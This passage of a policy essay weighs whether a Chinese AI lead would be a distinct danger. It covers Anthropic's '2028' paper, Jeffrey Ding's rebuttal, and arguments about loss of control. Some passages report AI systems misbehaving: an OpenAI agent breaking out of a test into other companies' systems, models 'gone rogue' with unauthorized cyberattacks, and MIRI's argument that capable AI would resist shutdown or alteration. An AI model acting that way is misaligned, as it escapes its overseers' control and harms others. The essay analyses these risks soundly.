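# The Alarm over Chinese AI: Whether It Would Be a Distinct Danger, and How the Fear Is Used in Domestic Politics

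## What is claimed about Chinese AI, and where the alarm began

Many American politicians, companies and researchers believe that advanced artificial intelligence from China would endanger the United States and its allies in a way that the same technology from an American company would not. This belief took hold in Washington after 2017, when the Chinese government set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. It has since shaped American policy on chip exports, military spending and domestic AI regulation. Critics answer that the technology is dangerous whoever builds it, or that the idea of a contest with China comes mostly from Americans.

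A recent statement of the alarm is a joint report on American companies that use Chinese AI models, published on 20 November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP (the Chinese Communist Party, which rules China). In the foreword, the two Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen write that the models' developers increasingly "answer to Beijing", that anyone with a few thousand dollars can strip the safeguards from the newest model of Zhipu, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions, and that nobody can still assume Chinese models trail safely six months behind in cybersecurity.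 Oddly, given these charges, they describe America as the country "racing to build 'Super Intelligence'", and Beijing as using stolen work to catch up.

### The basic terms

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, specialised chips repeatedly run the model over text and other data, and an algorithm makes small adjustments to the numbers to improve the output. *Compute* is the computing power needed to train the model and then run it for users. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes compute as the most important ingredient of a *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable models at a given time. That is the reasoning behind *export controls*, the American rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

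The leading American companies mostly keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while many Chinese developers publish theirs. Anyone can download, run and modify such an *open-weight model*, for example by retraining it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. AI labs everywhere do this to a limited extent, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). The American complaint is about the scale and the method. The House chairmen cite federal investigations which found that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

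The *lead* is the time, usually in months, between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. It can differ from one skill to another. As an example, the House chairmen cite a report by an American AI developer, which they do not name, that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had been deemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The gap was not much shorter than six months, but this time anybody could download Zhipu's model.

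*AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. The usual Chinese term translates more closely as "general-purpose AI" and suggests wide usefulness more than a goal to be reached. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. But in September 2026 President Trump told executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to International Business Times UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). In a federal document, the phrase may therefore mean no more than AI. The order does not bind Congress, and it is hard to tell which sense the House chairmen meant.

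### Four claims in one

The alarm usually combines four separate claims:

- The Chinese state would put advanced AI to worse uses than the United States would.
- Chinese developers take less care over safety.
- Chinese models are close behind American ones.
- China is racing to build AGI first.

People who hear the four claims together tend to treat evidence for one as evidence for the rest. For example, a Chinese model's high test score is good evidence that China is close behind, but it is no evidence that Beijing wants AGI or that the model's developers skipped their safety tests.

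The claim about the state's intentions is that the danger of AI depends on who controls it. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compared AI to the spider that gave Spider-Man his powers: it can make a superhero or a supervillain, and America is the superhero. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* quotes a more sober reason from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that China is "currently autocratic and operates a high-tech surveillance state". If the Party already uses technology to watch its citizens, it could use AI for the same purpose even if Chinese labs were the most careful in the world, lagged by five years and had no interest in AGI.

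A separate worry is that Chinese developers are careless, which could cause harm even if no one in Beijing intended it. The House chairmen describe a run of break-ins at large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports they cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. This could have happened without the Chinese state wanting it. Users can also strip the safeguards from any open-weight model, Chinese or not, and the same chairmen recommend that America build competitive open-weight models of its own. Supporting the claim would require comparing Chinese developers with American ones, who have had problems too. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes frontier models that have "gone rogue with unauthorized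 cyberattacks".

A country can also be close behind without racing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow the path American labs had taken. The article calls this "drafting", a cycling term for riding close behind the leader, where there is less wind and keeping pace takes much less effort. A rider in that position may be waiting to sprint past or may be content to stay there, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether China is racing. A country could also put everything it had into reaching AGI and still be years away from it.

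None of the four claims settles what a government should do, either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent treats China's closeness to the United States as a reason to keep going. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause." ChinaTalk accepts that China is close but argues that the United States could slow down and probably keep its lead, partly because Chinese labs would have fewer American advances to build on.

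People who distrust the Chinese state disagree just as much about what to do. Amodei wants tighter chip controls and a legal power for the US government to halt the development of models too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, also wanted America to beat China, but he argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* explains. Both have money at stake, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and Sacks has invested in several American technology companies. That is a reason to check their arguments, though it doesn't show that either is wrong.

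If Chinese developers are careless, Washington can keep their models out of federal systems, as the House chairmen propose, or press Beijing to raise its standards. If China is racing the United States to develop AI, the United States can speed up its own work or offer to stop if China does too. The choice between these policies depends on further judgments, such as how much a lead of a few months matters, or how likely American companies are to lose control of their own systems.

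### From the 2017 plan to Kimi K3

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, dates American fear of losing an AI race to 2017. That year China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the 2030 goal. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the Washington think tank CSIS soon declared, in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, that the United States faced a contest at least as consequential as the space race. Americans early on confused China's plan to become a world leader in AI with a plan to build AGI first. Also in 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions from the government to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, puts the beginning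 a little earlier, in the mid-2010s, when people in the industry began to cite an arms race with China as an argument against regulation. The two dates are compatible, since people in the industry may already have been making this argument when the Chinese plan gave them a document to cite.

In 2021 a government commission turned the fear into policy proposals. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that America was not sufficiently prepared. It asked for more federal research money, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

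The Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on advanced chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. According to Transformer, worry about AGI already played some part in that decision. It became central after OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Officials came to believe that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to secure lasting dominance over all rivals. If they were right about that advantage, a Chinese model that arrived six months early could prove decisive, rather than pose a familiar kind of commercial and military problem.

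Transformer's account comes from a critic who thinks the race is overstated. Transformer's main funder, the foundation once called Open Philanthropy, also paid for two of the research centres that Transformer credits with shaping the Biden policy. Some of the people involved in the policy have since changed roles. Tarun Chhabra, one of the officials to whom WIRED traced the controls, later spoke for Anthropic before a Senate committee, where Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the CCP close the gap.

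DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, on the day Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei acknowledged that the company had come close to American frontier models in some respects, and at lower cost. He thought many claims about the threat to American leadership were greatly overstated, but still concluded that chip controls now mattered even more. Sacks took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to cancel Biden's order, because the order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Within weeks, the release had become an argument for both restricting China and deregulating American AI.

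The Trump administration made the second argument official with its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its proposals include removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state laws on AI and speeding up the construction of data centres. The previous administration had also spoken of a race, but the goal was no longer to reach AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was near, and Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology.

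In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on key tests at a fraction of the cost. DW said China had narrowed its lag from as much as five years to a few months. Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over alleged theft through distillation. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying". Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center in Washington, credited the model more to talent, infrastructure and resources than to copying.

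The language grew stronger that autumn. On 8 September Bessent said that if China pulled away in AI "nothing else would matter", remarks that Bloomberg interpreted as aimed partly at Americans who object to data centres near their homes (*US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). To pull away, China would have to overtake the United States and then keep going, not just come close. A few days later Amodei published an essay that asked the industry to slow down and Washington to keep powerful chips from China. Beijing dismissed it as a Cold War script (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). That same weekend, Trump played down the need for checks on AI because he did not want to give up America's edge (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). In November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese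 companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centres abroad (Mint, *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*).

### The main positions

Anthropic, in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, argues that a Chinese lead would be a distinct danger because whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone else, and an authoritarian government should not be the one to do it. Others think the danger is the same whoever builds the system. In CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, some analysts warn that the race risks driving all of humanity "off a cliff". Transformer and several of the China specialists it interviewed see the race to AGI as largely an American story, which Washington and Silicon Valley have projected onto a Chinese government with other priorities. Bessent holds that America must win and so cannot slow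 down.

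## The case that a Chinese lead would be a danger of its own kind

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, makes the most complete argument for treating a Chinese lead as a separate danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* points out that Trump was visiting China that week and Congress was debating chip controls. Anthropic would benefit from the paper's recommendations because they would hold back Chinese competitors, and The Decoder reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition.

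Much of the argument is older than the paper. Amodei argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that democracies should have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives. Earlier that year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, made the military case in the essay series *Situational Awareness*, mainly in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*.

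Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, wrote the most detailed reply. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI about two weeks after the paper, compares Anthropic to a church and questions seven of its assumptions.

Anthropic's argument has roughly these premises:

1. Governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and AI could do that work instead.
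2. The CCP already uses AI for repression, and would use better AI for more of it.
3. It would sell the same tools to other autocrats.
4. Its army could put new AI capabilities into service within weeks.
5. Whoever first builds a dangerous model can use it before anyone else has a defence.
6. AI speeds up the development of better AI, so a small lead can grow until nobody can catch up.

The premises about fast armies, dangerous models and growing leads would hold for any country that was ahead. The case that a Chinese lead would be a distinct danger therefore depends on the premises about repression.

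### Repression without enforcers

Repression requires many people to watch cameras, read messages, make arrests and sometimes fire on crowds, and any of them might refuse. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argues that this has limited how repressive autocracies can be, because there are things most people will not do to others, even under orders. An AI system need not have any such limit.

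Amodei worries about four tools. Millions of armed drones could follow every citizen around. Surveillance systems could read a whole country's messages and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never openly said so. A chatbot with years of knowledge about someone could gradually change that person's opinions. And rulers could use AI as a strategic adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck". In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner adds that perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. A dictatorship with these tools might be the first to become permanent.

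These are forecasts, and some are much closer to happening than others. A program that reads messages would take far less work than a drone for every citizen, since people would have to build, charge and repair the drones. Amodei says that even China does not yet have surveillance on the scale he fears. A few people would still have to run the system, though a government can keep a few people loyal more easily than an army.

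Anthropic cites Xinjiang as evidence that the CCP would use such tools. State security agencies in that region of western China have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. This is good evidence, because the agencies used the technology when it became available, and on a scale that human staff alone could not have managed. Ding, who has written about AI and surveillance for years, does not dispute it and thinks people should be concerned.

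But Xinjiang, the best-supported part of the argument, is weak evidence that it matters who is ahead. The agencies did all this with technology well short of today's frontier. Beijing needs only an adequate model to read its citizens' messages, and it can have one while remaining a year behind American companies. Amodei comes close to conceding the point when he writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome within China".

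*Machines of Loving Grace* offers an answer to this. Amodei suggests that if democracies had the better AI, they could offer people in autocracies information and AI services that their governments lacked the technical ability to block. The lead would then matter to dissidents inside China. This hope is reasonable, but it depends on the outside world getting past China's censors, and Amodei does not explain how it would.

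China's domestic repression, as in Xinjiang, is not enough to show that it threatens people in other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own population, whereas foreigners need to know whether it is aggressive. Anthropic and Aschenbrenner offer some separate evidence of aggression. Anthropic cites Chinese hacking of foreign companies and government agencies, and Aschenbrenner cites Beijing's designs on Taiwan, though he admits that he does not know the Party's intentions. The case that China threatens foreigners has to rest on this evidence.

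The export of surveillance technology might make a Chinese lead a distinct danger. Anthropic says Chinese exports have already helped autocrats elsewhere stifle dissent, and that a Chinese lead in AI could strengthen repression around the world. Ding calls this technological determinism, the belief that a technology brings a particular kind of politics with it. Americans once expected the internet to liberate China, Russia and Iran, and it did not. ChinAI quotes two scholars of internet governance, Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think a Chinese-style internet is similarly unlikely to make governments repressive if they have not already embraced authoritarianism.

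That is a good reply to the fear that democracies will buy Chinese cameras and turn into dictatorships. It does not answer the narrower claim that such exports would make existing dictatorships more effective. Amodei also does not think that technology determines a country's politics. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, and thinks some uses of it tend to favour autocracy unless people work against them. The export premise therefore still holds, but the danger is mostly to people who already live under autocrats.

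Besides the CCP, Amodei's list of those who might misuse AI to seize or hold power includes democratic governments, in second place, and AI companies, in fourth. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* also warns that a small group could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy.

### How fast an army can change

*Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel's report for the Hudson Institute, says that the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as potentially decisive for military advantage. China's army, the People's Liberation Army, already buys commercial AI. Anthropic says the army uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support offensive hacking. The paper makes a much bolder claim, that when a model gains a new military skill, the government that controls it can deploy that skill "in weeks, not years".

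Ding has spent much of his career on the evidence against this. He argues that AI is a *general-purpose technology*, like electricity or the computer. Such a technology keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and brings its main benefits only after people have reorganised their other technology and their work around it. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained very little. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. In America this did not happen on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions.

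Armies and navies were no quicker to adopt new technology. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, find that electricity took many decades to change warfare, with some of the most important uses, such as radar, arriving only in the 1940s. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Equipment was one obstacle. Another was that captains had been in full command of their ships at sea, and senior officers saw that radio would let people on land give them orders.

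Submarines are a useful comparison because they did essentially one job. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and by 1913 every leading navy had a substantial fleet. Ding and Dafoe count this as quick, but thirteen years is longer than anyone at Anthropic thinks is available.

A navy that wanted submarines had to build them and train crews, but a hacking unit can run a better model on the servers it already has, so "weeks" seems plausible for hacking. It seems optimistic for drone swarms and very hard to believe for reorganising an army's supply lines, communications and chain of command. Ding notes that Anthropic's source for the claim is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing equipment has shrunk to weeks. Ukraine is fighting for its survival, and even there, he says, people have overhyped AI's role in drones.

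Ding's second objection is that China is bad at adopting new technology. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that even at parity in AI, China could probably direct more talent, capital and focus to military uses. Ding thinks his research debunks this. His 2023 testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, distinguished a country's ability to invent from its ability to spread inventions through its economy. On indicators of invention, China's average world ranking was 13.8, close to America's 11.9. On indicators of spread, it was 47.2, against 26.9 for the United States. In 2018 more than 85 per cent of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese share. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding also points to regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skills.

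The figures are old, and they describe businesses, not armies. Ding told the senators that his testimony was mainly about economic growth and that a focus on invention might be right for military power. He also repeated a judgment he had published with two colleagues, that China trailed in language models by "years, not months", but three years later the gap was a matter of months. This doesn't refute him, because a country can close the gap in invention and still adopt technology slowly, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on his older measurements. He addresses the military directly in a forthcoming paper, where he finds that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and personnel between its civilian and military sectors.

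Ding and Dafoe's history helps Anthropic's argument a little, because they do not think that countries behind in a general-purpose technology simply catch up. Before the First World War, the Russian military sponsored electrical research, trained scientists and produced relatively advanced electric mines, but Russia had no strong electrical industry to draw on. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, its armies had so few means of communication, and so little skill in encryption, that the Germans could listen to their marching orders, and they captured 100,000 Russian soldiers. If AI works the same way, the country with the broadest AI industry will have a large and lasting military advantage. Ding's research suggests that this contest will be slow and that the United States is well placed in it, but not that losing would be harmless.

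### First access to a dangerous model

Anthropic draws its most concrete premise from its own model, Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws without human help and chain several of them together into an attack. The company gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access and could have used it to break further into critical American infrastructure.

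Even a short lead is valuable because an attacker can use a software flaw only until someone repairs it. Whoever first has a tool that finds thousands of flaws can choose to repair or exploit them, and for a while nobody else has that choice. Zhipu's comparable model came only about five months after Mythos Preview, but Firefox's engineers had spent part of that time on repairs.

Ding grants this premise "some validity", because China's rules on reporting software vulnerabilities might oblige a lab to tell the government first. But he adds that the rules are vague about who must report and how serious a flaw must be, that the responsible ministry may not be able to handle the volume of reports, and that Chinese researchers still help disclose flaws. He also doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and sees the Firefox results as partly good news, because many of the browser's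 systems were fairly well protected.

These replies weaken the premise without defeating it. A government with authority over a company can ask for access without a well-drafted regulation. In a fictional scenario, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* has a senior official hint that labs should share breakthrough models with important ministries and large companies before release. The lab Z.ai, nervous about what it has built, then takes a plan to the internet regulator. This scenario doesn't require artificial general intelligence, an army that reorganises in weeks or a lead of several years. Slow diffusion wouldn't remove the danger either, because an intelligence agency could do a good deal of damage before the rest of the country had adopted the technology.

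### A lead that feeds itself

So far the argument supports the conclusion that a Chinese lead would be bad for America's computer security and for people who live under autocrats. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear something much larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in 2014 and meant "complete world domination" by it, according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. Amodei wrote in 2024 of a milder "robust military superiority", and Aschenbrenner wrote of "complete dominance".

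Aschenbrenner compares the military advantage from a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had no great advantage in numbers, but its military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten years of progress per calendar year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would give its holder about the coalition's margin over Iraq.

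By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead is worth about five years of progress, and armies have survived greater disadvantages than that. For a lead of months to be decisive, Aschenbrenner needs a faster process, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it within months. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Taken literally, that implies an even faster process, with more than four centuries of progress in three years.

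Aschenbrenner and Amodei both consider the objection that China and the United States have nuclear weapons and Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence could find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Amodei is less sure, but he suggests that AI might locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, or that surveillance and propaganda might subdue a country without any clear moment at which to threaten retaliation. He accepts that perhaps none of this is feasible, but says the stakes are too high to take the risk. His argument supports caution but gives little idea of how probable these outcomes are.

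All of this depends on the last premise. If each generation of AI helps to design the next, the country with the best AI will also improve fastest, and its lead will grow. Amodei calls this a "runaway advantage". He gave the premise less weight in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he expected that AI would probably be used to build better AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

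Ding concedes that self-improving AI could break the historical pattern, but he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and their jobs shifted from writing code to designing environments and feedback loops for the AI agents. Ding argues that if three engineers had to change this much, an economy or an army will need a long time to adapt. He is also tired of hearing that transformative AI is only a few years away. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, by May 2026 Anthropic expected it by 2028, and Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

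The joke about deadlines is fair, but when the technology is improving rapidly, a forecast that is off by a year or two is less wrong than a forecast of no progress. One ChinAI reader, who admired Ding's book, complained in a comment that the essay hardly took seriously the possibility of massive improvement on a short timeline. I think most readers of the exchange would agree that the commenter correctly identified where the two sides fail to address each other's arguments.

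Ding's history is about how long armies and factories take to adopt a new technology. The lab that builds a self-improving model is the first that has to adopt it, and AI labs adopt technology faster than anyone else. Amodei says models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. The gap between two labs could therefore keep growing even if the Chinese army or American steel mills were slow to change.

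It is unclear whether the gap will grow. South China Morning Post's *China races against US for AI’s holy grail* (2026) reports that Anthropic says its Mythos model is getting closer to full self-improvement, and that Chinese developers are trying to catch up. More and more Chinese scientists also see self-improvement as a path to AGI, but ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* reports that they do not expect a rapid explosion driven by software alone. A lead keeps growing only if the leader improves faster than its rivals can copy. That had not yet happened in 2026, when AI was already doing much of the coding but Chinese labs were still only months behind.

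The fear of lasting domination therefore depends on whether AI can improve itself, which the history of electricity cannot settle. The premises about repression, the export of surveillance tools and first access to hacking models would hold even if AI improved at an ordinary pace. The claim about armies is true of software but of little else.

### Two scenarios and an offer

Anthropic ends with two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, Washington has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. Most of the world runs on American AI, Chinese companies sell to a narrow group of autocracies, and democracies have time to set the rules.

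In the bad scenario, Washington has done too little. Anthropic warns in the paper's introduction that China might overtake America, but in the scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind. China does well because it puts slightly weaker models to use faster, at home and in its army, and sells them cheaply abroad on Huawei and Alibaba hardware. This fits oddly with the rest of the argument, because the United States would still reach each dangerous model first and China would have no lead to extend. The scenario is bad mostly because China adopts AI quickly, and Ding's evidence is strongest on the speed of adoption.

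Ding calls the pair of scenarios a false choice. He doubts that the world will have to choose between an all-American and an all-Chinese version of AI. The American company Perplexity, for instance, has offered its subscribers a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove the censorship and, later, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Ding says that other outcomes are more likely than either of Anthropic's but, citing a lack of time, does not describe them. One possibility that follows from his own research is that China stays close behind in models but takes many years to make full use of them.

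A larger lead also appeals to Anthropic because it would allow more time for safety work. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe, and Aschenbrenner thinks a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Ding is not convinced that a large American lead produces safer outcomes, and points out that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on safety.

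In 2024 Amodei called his plan for using the lead an "entente strategy", crediting a forthcoming paper from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and build up military superiority. It would also offer a share in the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy, rather as the American programme Atoms for Peace had offered civilian nuclear technology. Eventually even the coalition's worst adversaries would find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won.

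The 2026 version gives more specific terms. Members would share chips, defend one another and keep authority over their own affairs. Countries that are not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, which include rejecting AI-powered repression. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark had already called the whole strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

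The Party would have to give up tools it uses to stay in power, which would be a major concession. Aschenbrenner would ask for less. Under his proposal, once the United States was clearly winning, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept common safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI. The Party would probably find that offer easier to accept, and it could go on using AI in Xinjiang.

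## The case that the danger is the same whoever builds the system

Anthropic's good scenario, Amodei's coalition and Aschenbrenner's offer to Beijing all assume that the winner can control what it has built. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes two schools of thought that disagree about this. Both think superintelligence could arrive within years and that AI will speed up its own development. One expects the first country with superintelligence to control it and dominate all the others. The other expects its operators to lose control of it, and expects it to wipe out or permanently disempower everybody. Who the operators are matters a great deal if they can control the system, but it is hard to see how their nationality would matter if they can't.

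A separate argument grants that the operators will keep control, and asks which Americans they would be.

### Why the winner might lose too

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the starkest case for expecting it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

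MIRI's *The Problem* argues that AI companies want systems that can finish long, complicated projects, and that such a system has to keep working towards its goal when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish does this in a small way when it adjusts its plan to each of its opponent's moves and keeps playing to win. Gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the paper concludes that a very capable system would tend to resist people who tried to stop or alter it.

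This would be fine if the system had the right goal, but developers cannot write a goal directly into a model. They train it until it behaves well, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served people well until they invented junk food. Engineers usually find such mistakes by letting things fail and then fix them, but they might not get a second try with a system much cleverer than they are.

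This argument applies to any lab that trains models in roughly the current way, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

On their book's website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call AI development "a race to suicide" and say that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to hurry. They want an international ban, backed by military force if a country insists on going ahead. They say people who expect some country to cheat are probably imagining a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, and they concede that some government might be reckless enough to try at those odds. Their argument therefore depends on the odds being much worse.

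Tegmark starts from a weaker premise, that AGI will probably arrive before anyone has worked out how to control it. In *The Hopium Wars*, his essay attacking Amodei's entente strategy, he distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks the strategy virtually guarantees that China will race too, and that both countries will then cut corners on safety.

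Tegmark repeated the point in July 2026, after an experimental OpenAI agent had broken out of a test and into other companies' systems. Asked about the incident and about calls for regulation, Trump said that "whoever wins with AI is going to win." Tegmark responded on Democracy Now!'s *Less Regulated Than Sandwiches* that whoever builds superintelligence first will lose, and so will the rest of the world. He told viewers to visit a zoo and notice which species is in the cages. The comparison is weak because developers have at least some influence over the systems they build, whereas zoo animals had no part in designing humans.

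Tegmark co-founded an institute that campaigns on AI risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to promote, so their reasoning has to be judged on its merits. Informed readers disagree about whether it is sound. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and thought its conclusion went beyond what anyone can yet know.

### Three ways to lose a race

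In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that racing China to superintelligence would expose the United States to the dangers of being overtaken, starting a war and losing control of the technology. They do not claim that catastrophe is certain.

The simplest risk in an AI race is being overtaken, since at most one country can win and it may not be America. A country that is not racing may also start if its rival keeps saying that a race is under way.

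AI could lead to war in several ways. Military AI leaves less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might be tempted to let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could each believe they were stronger and be willing to fight. If one country seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, the other might attack while it still could. Taiwan adds to these risks because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and its status is already disputed.

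Rendall and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI programme. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the rival, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power's data centres to prevent something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

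In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing from the assumptions usually used to justify it. These are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments care above all about survival. If both are true, the country that is losing has a reason to do something desperate. The argument only works against people who believe in the decisive advantage, so someone who wants American models to be six months ahead for ordinary commercial and military reasons can ignore it.

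The third danger is loss of control, which racing makes more likely because an unsafe system is quicker and easier to build than a safe one. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. It encourages secrecy, so outsiders know less about the risks, and hinders cooperation between American and Chinese researchers. Even careful developers will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

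Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly to buy time for safety. Rendall and colleagues think he took for granted that China would not attack first, that Washington could then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules, and that an American government would want to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would.

Only the third of these dangers is the same whichever country builds the system. Being overtaken by China is bad because it matters who wins. So Rendall and colleagues have shown that a race is a risky way to keep China from leading, but not that a Chinese lead would be harmless.

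### How much the builder still matters

Suppose somebody is going to build a superintelligence and will lose control of it with probability *p*, whichever country they are in. If they lose control, the result is equally bad for everyone. The builder's identity matters only if they keep control, which has probability 1 − *p*, so the fear of China applies only in that case.

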